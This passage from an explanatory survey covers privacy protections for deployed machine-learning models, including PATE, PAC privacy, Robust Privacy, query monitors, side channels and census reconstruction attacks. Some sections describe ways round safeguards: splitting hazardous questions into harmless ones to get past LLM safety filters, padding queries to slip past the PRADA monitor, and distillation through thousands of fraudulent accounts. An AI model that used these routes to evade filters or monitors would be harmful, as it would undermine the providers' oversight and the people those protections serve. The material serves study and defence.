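| 70 to 30 | 40 | 86.5% | 85.4% |
| 55 to 45 | 10 | 62.1% | 59.8% |
| 175 to 75 | 100 | 98.8% | 98.7% |

A clear majority usually still wins after the noise is added, and changing one vote makes little difference to the outcome. In the close vote, the system often releases the wrong label, and changing one vote has about twice as much effect. The third row has the same proportions as the first but 250 teachers, and it shows why PATE works best with many teachers. The hospital can't keep adding teachers, though, because each would have fewer records to learn from. With 250 teachers trained to classify handwritten digits, a single teacher was right 83.9% of the time on average, while the noisy vote was right 93.2% of the time.

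### How the budget runs out

Noise with a scale of 20 gives each answer an epsilon of 0.1 under the paper's theorem, although the paper reports 0.05 in its description of the experiments. Under simple composition, the epsilons of 1,000 answers add up to 100. One record could then change the probability of a result by a factor of about 10⁴³, so the guarantee would give no meaningful protection.

More careful accounting lowers the total for 1,000 answers to about 26, if the guarantee may fail with a probability of one in a million. Papernot and colleagues reduced it further, to 8.19 in one experiment, by counting less privacy loss for answers with a clear majority. A total of 8.19 still lets one record change a probability by a factor of about 3,600.

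Under this accounting, the total depends on how the teachers voted, and so on the private data. Publishing it could therefore reveal something about that data, much as the refusals of the early query auditors did, so the provider has to add noise to the total as well. The 2016 paper reports its totals without this noise.

PATE keeps privacy loss from growing with every query by using the teachers only to train another model, called the student. The provider collects unlabeled, non-sensitive records, such as a public medical dataset, and labels some of them by a noisy vote of the teachers. The student is trained on these labels and never on the private records. It can then answer any number of queries with no further privacy loss. The provider can publish the student's parameters but keeps the teachers secret.

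The total epsilon is smaller when the student needs fewer labels. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) reduced it further by withholding labels when the teachers disagreed. The system adds noise to the largest vote count and gives no label if the result is below a threshold, so the decision to withhold a label is also private. They also switched to Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values less often. The table compares students trained with each method.

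| Task | Method | Labels used | Total epsilon | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2016 | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 2018 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers | 2016 | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| House numbers | 2018 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Income (census) | 2016 | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
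| Income (census) | 2018 | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| 150 printed symbols | 2016 | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| 150 printed symbols | 2018 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

The printed symbols are the most realistic test because some symbols were much rarer than others and at least a tenth of the labels were wrong. Adding privacy reduced accuracy most on this test. The teachers were trained on a total of 65 million images, far more than any hospital has patients.

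### Private predictions or private training

A provider can instead add noise while training the model. The privacy guarantee then covers any number of answers, so the choice depends partly on how many queries the provider expects.

In *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, van der Maaten and Hannun (2020) compared the two approaches on handwritten digits, using simple linear models and a total epsilon of 1. A noisy vote among 256 models was more accurate than private training only up to about 80 answers. When they allowed the guarantee to fail with a probability of one in 100,000, two methods of private training did at least as well as the vote for any number of answers. Adding noise directly to a single model's scores did badly throughout.

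In *DP-UTIL*, Jarin and Eshete (2021) compared five places to add noise, from the training data to the predictions, and found that adding it to the predictions reduced accuracy the least. But membership inference attacks also extracted more information from those models, so some of the accuracy came from weaker privacy.

Published figures for students are more favourable. On handwritten digits, the 2016 student reached 98.0% accuracy with an epsilon of 2.04, while the best-known private training method of that year reached 97% with an epsilon of 8. But the student also had extra unlabelled pictures. Public data help private training too. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the best privately trained models with an epsilon of 1 are right 72.3% of the time when trained from scratch and 94.7% when first trained on public pictures.

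Theorists have studied whether private prediction methods must limit how many queries they answer. According to *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024), the number of queries that earlier methods could answer grew at most with the square of the number of training records. In 2023 researchers defined "everlasting" prediction, which has no such limit.

### Testing how much private predictions leak

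A proof of differential privacy sets an upper limit on how much a system leaks, while a leakage test sets a lower limit, because a successful attack shows that the system leaks at least that much. In *Auditing Private Prediction*, Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) ran the first such tests on private prediction. Their attackers try to tell from a system's answers which of two datasets, differing in one record, it used.

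They simulated three attackers. The first adds an ordinary record to the data and sends the same query repeatedly. The second also repeats a query but adds a deliberately mislabeled record. The third can also tamper with the data but can send only ordinary queries, like those used to train a student. Each answer leaks so little that a test needed about 100 million trials per query. The researchers therefore mostly simulated the teachers' votes from a smaller number of trained models.

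PATE leaked the least of the three voting systems tested, and almost nothing to the attacker limited to ordinary queries. PATE shuffles the records among the teachers, and each teacher in these tests learned from a few hundred records, so adding one seldom changed a vote.

PromptPATE, a version of PATE for language models, leaked almost as much as the theory allows when the attacker could repeat a query. All its teachers are the same language model, but each has a different private example in its prompt. The model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so an attacker who changes one example can reliably flip one teacher's vote. An attacker can also write an example that tells the model how to vote on every query, so PromptPATE leaked a significant amount even through ordinary queries.

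CaPC, a system in which organisations such as hospitals each contribute a teacher trained on their own fixed data, fell between the two. Sharing the work this way also brings the risk of corrupted teachers. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that existing versions of PATE assume honest teachers, and that attacks can become far more powerful if someone corrupts them.

A provider can block the repeated queries by storing each answer and returning it whenever the same query arrives, as MemGuard does, but an attacker could still try slightly different queries. Chadha and colleagues also caution that PATE's good result may partly reflect weak attacks, since they looked for more damaging records to add and found none.

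In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested other ways of protecting the private examples in a language model's prompt. In half of their trials, they replaced one example with a canary, usually a random string of characters. They then asked a question worded to make the model answer differently if the canary was present. For example, if a tester detects 50% of the canaries and raises false alarms in 10% of the other trials, the true epsilon is at least ln(0.5 / 0.1), or about 1.6.

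The leakage measured from a noisy vote rose with the theoretical epsilon and then levelled off well below it, apparently because the system divides the examples among several prompts before the vote. When the researchers put all the examples in one prompt, the gap between measurement and theory closed, so dividing them gives some protection even without noise. Dividing them also makes the answers worse, and the system's answers were never as good as those from an ordinary prompt, however little noise it added.

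The tests also covered defences without a privacy proof, one of which used GPT-5 to block replies that revealed private information. This filter stopped a cruder attack that tried to make the model recite its examples, but Choi and colleagues' questions still revealed whether the canary was present. For the private methods, the testers read the output straight after the noisy vote, before the system turned it into a reply, so an ordinary user would probably learn less.

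### PAC privacy: noise that depends on stability

PATE adds the same amount of noise whether or not the teachers agree. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, add less noise to answers that would hardly change if the training data were different. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. Their method has five steps:

1. The provider draws 128 random subsets of its records, so that each record is in exactly 64 of them, and trains a model on each subset.
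2. It secretly picks one of these models to answer every query.
3. When a query arrives, it runs all 128 models and measures how much their answers vary.
4. It adds Gaussian noise in proportion to this variation and releases the label with the highest result.
5. It works out what an observer could now infer about which subset it picked, and uses this to set the noise for the next query.

The guarantee limits mutual information, which measures how much the answers tell an observer, on average, about the secret subset. The provider chooses a budget b for each query. When the models choose between two labels,

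variance of the noise = variance of the models' answers / 2b

The budgets add up, and the total limits how often an attacker can be right about whether Maria's record was in the secret subset. A coin toss would be right half the time. The attacker's success rate p must satisfy

p × ln(2p) + (1 − p) × ln(2(1 − p)) ≤ total budget

With b at 2⁻³², or about 0.0000000002, a million answers use a total of 0.00023, and p can be at most 51.08%.

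Labels need less noise than confidence scores because they are more stable. Suppose all 128 models label a patient "high risk", with scores between 0.71 and 0.88. The provider can release the label without noise because the models agree on it, but the scores vary and would need a lot of noise. The table gives accuracy on four tasks. The last two columns are for a budget of 2⁻³² per query.

| Task | Model trained on all the data | Secret model, no noise | Noise on labels | Noise on scores |
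|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (census) | 87.4% | 87.2% | 85.8% | 50.2% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 97.4% | 95.8% | 87.8% | 33.4% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 84.0% | 77.8% | 56.1% | 31.6% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 87.1% | 85.1% | 69.1% | 50.0% |

At looser budgets the difference disappears. With b at 2⁻⁸, noisy scores gave 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and noisy labels 93.5%.

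These averages don't show how much the noise varies between queries. By the formula, at 2⁻³² the variance of the noise is about two billion times the variance of the answers. If even one of the 128 models disagrees with the rest, the released label is close to a random choice between the two candidates. Nearly all the accuracy above chance must therefore come from queries on which every model agrees. This would explain why tightening the budget from 2⁻¹⁶ to 2⁻³² barely changed the results. A doctor asking about a borderline patient would often get a random label. The provider could at least warn the doctor, because revealing the amount of noise doesn't weaken the guarantee.

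Zhu and colleagues used this knowledge of the noise to train a student model. They labelled 210,000 public pictures, kept the 40% whose labels were least likely to be wrong, and trained the student on those. It classified 91.9% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, and an attacker with access to it could guess membership correctly at most 50.49% of the time.

They also compared the method with a PATE-style vote. Under the same limit on membership inference, the vote's accuracy fell towards random guessing as the number of queries grew, while the new method's accuracy stayed level. The comparison probably understates how well PATE can perform, because it left out the accounting that counts less privacy loss when a vote has a clear majority.

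The paper converts its limits into epsilons, such as 0.04 for a million answers, but these match differential privacy only in how well an attacker can infer membership. Differential privacy holds for any dataset and every possible output. PAC privacy limits an average over the random choice of subset, so it depends on how the provider made that choice. With this method, the provider must also run 128 models for each query.

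### Robust Privacy: the same answer for similar people

The methods described so far protect people in the training data. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for the person a query is about, who may not be in that data. In the paper's example, a health app recommends insulin to a user, and someone who sees the recommendation and already knows the user's other details works out the user's body mass index. The defence makes the app give the same answer to everyone whose data are similar enough.

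It borrows a technique called randomised smoothing from research on making classifiers hard to fool. The system makes thousands of copies of the query, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and releases the most common label. A theorem then gives a radius R within which the label cannot change:

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a cautious estimate of the share of copies with the winning label, p₂ is the same for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. With σ = 1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 1.28. If one unit stands for ten years of age, the label stays the same for an otherwise identical patient up to 12.8 years older or younger.

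The system estimates these shares from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee can fail. If the provider sets the probability of failure at 1%, an attacker trying to distinguish the patient from one of these neighbours is right at most 50.5% of the time.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts which insurance customers are at high risk. The attacker knows everything about a customer except age, sees the label "high risk", and searches for the youngest age that would still produce it. Without the defence, the possible ages spanned a median of 23.5 years, counting back from 60. The strongest smoothing widened this to 30.0 years but reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 84.2%. Milder smoothing gave a range of 27.7 years and an accuracy of 92.9%. The defence therefore added 4.2 to 6.5 years to the range, a modest gain for the loss of accuracy.

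The defence did much better against a model inversion attack on a face classifier that returned only labels, cutting the attack's success rate from 73% to 4%. At a setting where the attack still succeeded 21% of the time, the classifier was 98.4% accurate, while private training lowered accuracy to 61.7% for similar protection. Smoothing does not stop an attacker from training a copy of the model on its answers. It also does not protect users from the provider, which receives the original record and could skip the smoothing.

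### Whom each guarantee protects

| Method | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| PATE, or a student trained by it | One person's training record, including any single value in it | The query subject |
| PAC privacy, as tested | Whether a record was in the secret subset | The query subject, and possibly values in the records |
| Robust Privacy | The query subject, compared with people within the radius | Training records, and larger differences between people |

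The proof for PAC privacy assumes an attacker who already knows every record in the pool and wants to know only which subset the provider picked. Such an attacker already knows Maria's diagnosis, so the limit of 51.08% does not apply to an insurer trying to infer it.

None of the three methods prevents inferences that rest on population statistics. Suppose Maria's insurer knows that she was readmitted and submits her record, with and without diabetes, to a PATE system with 250 teachers. With diabetes, 230 teachers vote "high risk", and without it, 200 vote "low risk". Noise at a scale of 20 leaves both majorities in place more than 99% of the time, and the insurer guesses that she has diabetes. The link between diabetes and readmission appears in every teacher's records, so removing Maria's record would hardly have changed the votes. PAC privacy would add no noise if its 128 models agreed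 on each version.

Robust Privacy would prevent this attack if its radius were large enough to cover both versions of the record, because both would then get the same label. But the model would then ignore diabetes when assessing Maria, which a doctor would not want.

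## Auditing and limiting queries to deployed systems, 2018 to 2026

Maria's insurer needs only two answers from the readmission model, one for her record with diabetes and one for her record without it. A provider that cannot hide the difference with noise could try to stop the insurer from collecting both. Auditors of statistical databases similarly refused to release two totals that differed by one person.

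Their method doesn't carry over to models. An auditor of salary totals can rely on linear algebra, but a neural network calculates its answers from parameters shaped by all the training records together, so no simple equation connects a risk score of 0.62 to one patient's diagnosis. The insurer also combines the two answers with its knowledge from another source that Maria was readmitted. The answers would be harmless without that knowledge, and the hospital cannot know which users have such information. An attacker can also often open many accounts, so one account's query log may contain only a small part of the attack.

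### Monitors for unusual queries

Some providers' defences therefore examine the queries and ignore what the answers reveal. An early example, *PRADA* (2018), describes a monitor for catching customers who copy a model by training an imitation on its answers. Copying takes many queries, and the copier typically makes most of them by altering earlier ones in steps of a fixed size. The monitor works on one customer at a time:

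1. For each new query, it finds the most similar query in a stored selection of the customer's earlier ones that received the same label. It records the distance between the two.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops the extreme values and measures how well the rest fit a bell curve. The result, W, lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit.
3. It raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold that the provider has chosen.

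The distances between honest customers' queries tended to follow a bell curve, while attackers trying to copy the model changed their queries in fixed steps, which produced spikes. On a model that recognizes handwritten digits, a monitor that tracked these distances caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, with no false alarms. It caught a third, slower attack after 5,560 queries.

Detection was harder for traffic signs, where a threshold that avoided all false alarms missed one of the four attacks. A stricter threshold caught all four but raised many false alarms about a realistic kind of customer, a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. A threshold between the two raised an alarm on 0.6% of blocks of 50 honest queries, or about one alarm per 8,300 queries.

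*D-ADD* (2025) found that the PRADA monitor misses newer copying attacks, including one that sends ordinary pictures from unrelated collections. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) warns that monitors of this kind may also fail against an attacker who imitates honest use. *PRADA* itself estimated that an attacker who knew its method could still copy a model undetected by adding three to ten harmless queries for every useful one.

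Other monitors flag queries that are too similar to earlier ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) points out that these may flag a series of stills from one security camera. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues derived upper limits on how many attacks such monitors can detect at a given rate of false alarms. A provider can choose a better measure of similarity, but adjusting the threshold does not remove the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

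### Two queries per person

Attribute inference is harder to detect than copying a model because it takes so few queries. At two queries per person, testing 1,000 people for a yes-or-no attribute takes 2,000 queries. If the service allows each account 100 queries a day, one account would need 20 days, but 20 accounts could finish in one day without any of them sending enough queries for PRADA's test to begin.

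A daily query limit is more useful against attacks that need many queries about each person. The label-only membership attacks on tabular records used 10,000 queries per record, which would take one account 100 days at a limit of 100 queries a day.

How well either kind of limit works depends on how hard it is to get another account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. The companies wanted to copy the model's abilities, not to infer anyone's attributes, but the same number of accounts, each limited to 100 queries a day, could test 1.2 million people a day for a yes-or-no attribute at two queries per person. A hospital that gives accounts only to its own doctors faces a much smaller risk than a public website.

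A monitor for attribute inference could look for pairs of records that differ only in a sensitive field, but honest users send such pairs too. A doctor may want to know how a patient's risk would change without diabetes, and a researcher checking a model for discrimination may submit the same record with a different race. If 300 of a hospital's 1,000 doctors sent at least one such pair in a month, and an insurer used one further account for attacks, an alarm triggered by a single pair would flag all 300 doctors along with the insurer. Requiring 50 pairs from one account would flag far fewer doctors, but the insurer could test 49 patients before triggering the alarm.

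The provider also has to decide what to do after an alarm. "PRADA: Protecting Against DNN Model Stealing Attacks" suggests blocking the customer or secretly returning the second or third most likely label, which would make a copied model less accurate. If a hospital's queries set off a false alarm, changing the label would give a doctor a deliberately wrong prediction about a patient.

### Refusals that reveal other people's data

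A provider can catch an attacker who uses several accounts by comparing each query with those of all its users. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed that this lets an attacker learn what other users have submitted. They tested a monitor that rejects any picture similar to one already submitted by any user. Acting as ordinary users, they submitted 1,000 pictures. Then, acting as an attacker, they submitted the same 1,000 along with 1,000 new ones. The monitor rejected all the old pictures and none of the new ones, so the attacker could tell exactly which pictures other users had sent.

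If the hospital used a monitor that refuses queries resembling earlier ones, an insurer could submit Maria's record and learn from a refusal that someone had probably entered it before. The refusal would not reveal whether she has diabetes, because her record would resemble the doctor's query with or without that diagnosis. A monitor that refused only exact copies would reveal whether she has diabetes, because it would refuse the version with the correct diagnosis and answer the other.

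Early database auditors also leaked information through their refusals. Simulatable auditing prevented this by basing each refusal only on information the user already had. A monitor that considers only the user's own queries meets this condition, but Debenedetti and colleagues note that it cannot stop an attacker with several accounts. They suggest that a monitor that pools queries across users could instead wait for a random number of similar queries before refusing, but they did not test this.

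Filters on a model's output can also reveal information about its training data. Some coding assistants block replies that repeat their training data. If an assistant fails to complete a passage that should be easy to complete, the filter has probably blocked it, and the passage was probably in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to work out that the training data of GitHub's assistant Copilot ended around October 2021. In a simulation, they added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to a filter's list and recovered about 90% of them, although the model had never been trained on the keys. Each key took about 340,000 queries, so a daily query limit would be a strong defence.

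A system can also avoid refusing openly. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, designed a defence called Mirabel for assistants that search a private collection of documents. A query that tests whether a particular document is in the collection usually resembles that document far more than any other. Mirabel flags the query if its similarity to the closest document exceeds

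mean + standard deviation × [√(2 ln n) + c / √(2 ln n)]

The mean and standard deviation describe the query's similarity to all the other documents, n is the number of documents, and c depends on the false alarm rate the operator accepts. For 10,000 documents and a rate of 5%, the limit is about five standard deviations above the mean. Mirabel then leaves out the closest document and lets the assistant answer from the rest. This hides the document from an attacker, but also from a doctor who pastes in a sentence from Maria's discharge letter and asks what it means. The doctor would get an answer based on other documents, without a warning.

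### Automated attacks on query systems

Modern statistical databases combine several of the old defences. Diffix, a commercial system, hides small counts and adds several layers of noise to the rest. TableBuilder, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics uses for census tables, hides counts of four or fewer and changes others by up to two. Both give the same answer whenever a user repeats a query, so the user can't remove the noise by averaging repeated answers.

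Experts had needed months to find weaknesses in such systems by hand. Creţu, Cully and Houssiau (2022), in *QuerySnout*, and their co-author Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye automated the search. Their attacker knows five facts about a target, knows that nobody else in the database shares all five, and can run a copy of the system's software on other data. The program works as follows:

1. It builds thousands of practice databases that contain the target, with the secret value set at random to 0 or 1.
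2. It makes up 100 random sets of 100 counting queries each.
3. It runs each set on the practice databases and trains a simple model to predict the secret value from the answers.
4. It keeps the best sets, makes small random changes to copies of the better ones, and repeats the test for up to 200 rounds.
5. It sends the winning set to the real system and applies the trained model to the answers.

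The researchers assigned the secret values at random, so population statistics could not help infer them, and guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the results on census data from the Adult dataset. The last three rows are for a simple system that adds Laplace noise and enforces a total privacy budget (ε).

| System | Best earlier attack | QuerySnout, attacker has similar data | QuerySnout, attacker knows everything except the secret |
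|---|---|---|---|
| Diffix | 76.3% | 77.8% | 90.2% |
| TableBuilder | 76.1% | 84.5% | 98.1% |
| Laplace noise, ε = 1 | 69.2% | 62.9% | 64.2% |
| Laplace noise, ε = 5 | 95.6% | 94.2% | 95.4% |
| Laplace noise, ε = 10 | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.5% |

Nearly all of the program's success against Diffix and TableBuilder came from pairs of counts that differ only in whether they can include the target. This is the tracker attack from 1979, which the program rediscovered in many slightly different versions whose errors partly cancelled.

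Limiting the number of queries helped surprisingly little. The attack on Diffix was right 69.3% of the time with 10 queries, compared with 77.8% with 100. A small privacy budget gave firmer protection. Creţu and colleagues prove that no attack on the Laplace system can beat the attack in the second column, which is right about 70% of the time at an ε of 1. At an ε of 5 or 10, the Laplace system protected these people less than Diffix did against an attacker with similar data.

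These figures apply to people with a unique combination of known facts and come from tests on a simplified version of TableBuilder. In practice, an analyst may also have to sign in and explain unusual queries. *QueryCheetah* (2024) sped up the search and extended it to membership inference, which makes such testing more practical for both attackers and system owners.

### Reconstructing people from published tables

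A statistics office that publishes a fixed set of tables has no queries to monitor. It still has to check that the tables do not reveal too much together. The US Census Bureau tested its 2010 tables by reconstruction, as Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2026), in *Automated Privacy Risk Estimation of Limited Fixed Aggregate Statistics*, describe. A program treats the number of people of each possible kind, such as 34-year-old white Hispanic women, as an unknown whole number. Each published count then gives an equation:

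sum of the unknowns that fit the description = published count

The program searches for numbers that satisfy every equation, which gives a complete list of people consistent with the tables. Travis Dick and colleagues later proposed training a generator of artificial records instead, until its output matches the published figures.

Critics object that several lists often fit the same tables, especially when the office publishes few figures, so a matching list may not be the true one. The reconstructed people also have no names, so an attacker needs other information to find Maria among them. Even a correct guess about her ethnicity may depend little on the reconstruction, as Francis showed by guessing each census block's majority group. Similarly, Mao and colleagues found that when they left the natural patterns in their data, an attacker with similar records could infer the sensitive attribute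 almost perfectly without seeing any of the tables.

The researchers tested their attack, DeSIA, on public, already disguised census records for ten groups of at least 454 people each, releasing one count for every four people. They replaced the sensitive attribute, whether a person is Hispanic, with random values so that it could not be guessed from the rest of the record. The attacker knows the rest of the target's record. DeSIA first finds a list of people that fits the counts, then searches for another that fits but gives the target a different value. If there is none, the first value must be correct. Otherwise, DeSIA simulates 20,000 similar datasets and trains a model to estimate the more likely value from the counts.

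DeSIA had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the best reconstruction attack. At a false positive rate of 0.001, its true positive rate was 0.14, so among 1,000 people with the attribute and 1,000 without it, an attacker would correctly identify 140 and wrongly identify one. When the attacker had no similar records and had to generate artificial ones from the published counts, the true positive rate was still 0.10. Much of this success came from the stage that proves values, which alone identified 9% of the people with the attribute.

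DeSIA could also be used for auditing. Checking whether counts prove a yes-or-no fact can take unmanageably long in the worst case, but here it took about five seconds per person. The whole attack took about three minutes per person, so an office could test a group of 454 people in roughly a day on one machine and withhold or blur the tables that exposed them. The office would still not know whether a better attack exists. Laplace noise gradually weakened DeSIA, but the attack still worked at some of the noise levels tested.

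### Harmless answers that add up

An auditor of a language model has no equations to work with. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety filters judge one reply at a time and so miss an attacker who asks a series of harmless questions and combines the answers. In the paper's experiments, a smaller model acted as the attacker and tried to answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry that a filter would have blocked.

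They measure the leak by how much the attacker's belief in the correct answer rises:

leakage = belief after × ln(belief after / belief before)

If the attacker's confidence in the correct answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but its leakage is only 0.02 because the attacker still thinks the correct answer is very unlikely. On the biology questions, asking harmless questions leaked about twice as much as an automated attempt to make the model break its rules (0.95 against 0.43 with one attacking model, 0.59 against 0.28 with another) and set off the filters less often. The advantage was smaller on chemistry and, with one of the two attacking models, could have been due to chance.

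The argument also applies to personal data, although the experiments did not involve any. An insurer might ask a scheduling assistant whether Maria has a yearly eye examination, whether she needs lunch at a fixed time and whether her hotel room must have a refrigerator. Together, the replies might raise the insurer's estimate of the probability that she has diabetes from 10% to 80%, a leakage of 1.66, even though none of them mentions the disease.

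Glukhov and colleagues show how a provider could limit the total. If no single answer leaks more than ε on average, whatever the attacker asks and already believes, then

expected leakage from k answers ≤ k × ε + overlap

The overlap term measures how much the answers depend on one another, given what the attacker believed at the start. It is zero if they are independent in this sense, or if the model always gives the same reply to the same question. To keep each answer within ε, the system returns the real reply with probability

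t = ε / (largest expected leakage from one answer)

and otherwise returns a blank. If ε is larger than the largest leakage, it always returns the real reply.

This makes the system much less useful. Suppose one answer could leak up to 1.66, and the provider wants to keep the total leak from ten answers, with no overlap, below 0.5. Each answer may then leak 0.05, so t is 3%, and 97 of every 100 replies are blank. Honest users lose the same share of replies wherever the provider applies the rule. A separate theorem shows that any other method with the same limit has a similar problem when an honest user wants nearly the same information as the attacker. For example, Maria's doctor has good reason to ask about her eye examinations.

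The proof assumes that the blanks reveal nothing. Random blanks meet this condition because the system chooses them by chance, without looking at Maria's file. An assistant that refused only when the true answer pointed to diabetes would reveal the diagnosis, as the database auditors' refusals did. The provider must also count the answers across all of an attacker's accounts, but it cannot count what the attacker learns from another company's model. For a real language model, nobody can check every possible question to find the largest leakage, so the bound is more useful for understanding the problem than for setting a limit.

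### When a model counts as anonymous

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so a company has a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that authorities should assess each claim case by case, because a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous (EDPB, 2024). For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about the people whose data was used to develop it, including by probabilistic methods, must be insignificant. The likelihood that somebody could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. Authorities have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used".

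A hospital that relies on a limit of 100 queries a day would therefore have to consider how easily an insurer could open more accounts. It would also have to consider ordinary users, because the test includes data obtained by accident. The test sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so authorities could disagree about an attack like DeSIA, which exposes one person in seven with very few false positives but leaves the attributes of most others uncertain. The test also covers only people whose data was used to develop the model. If the hospital had never used Maria's record to develop its model, the model could pass the test and still help her insurer guess that she has diabetes.
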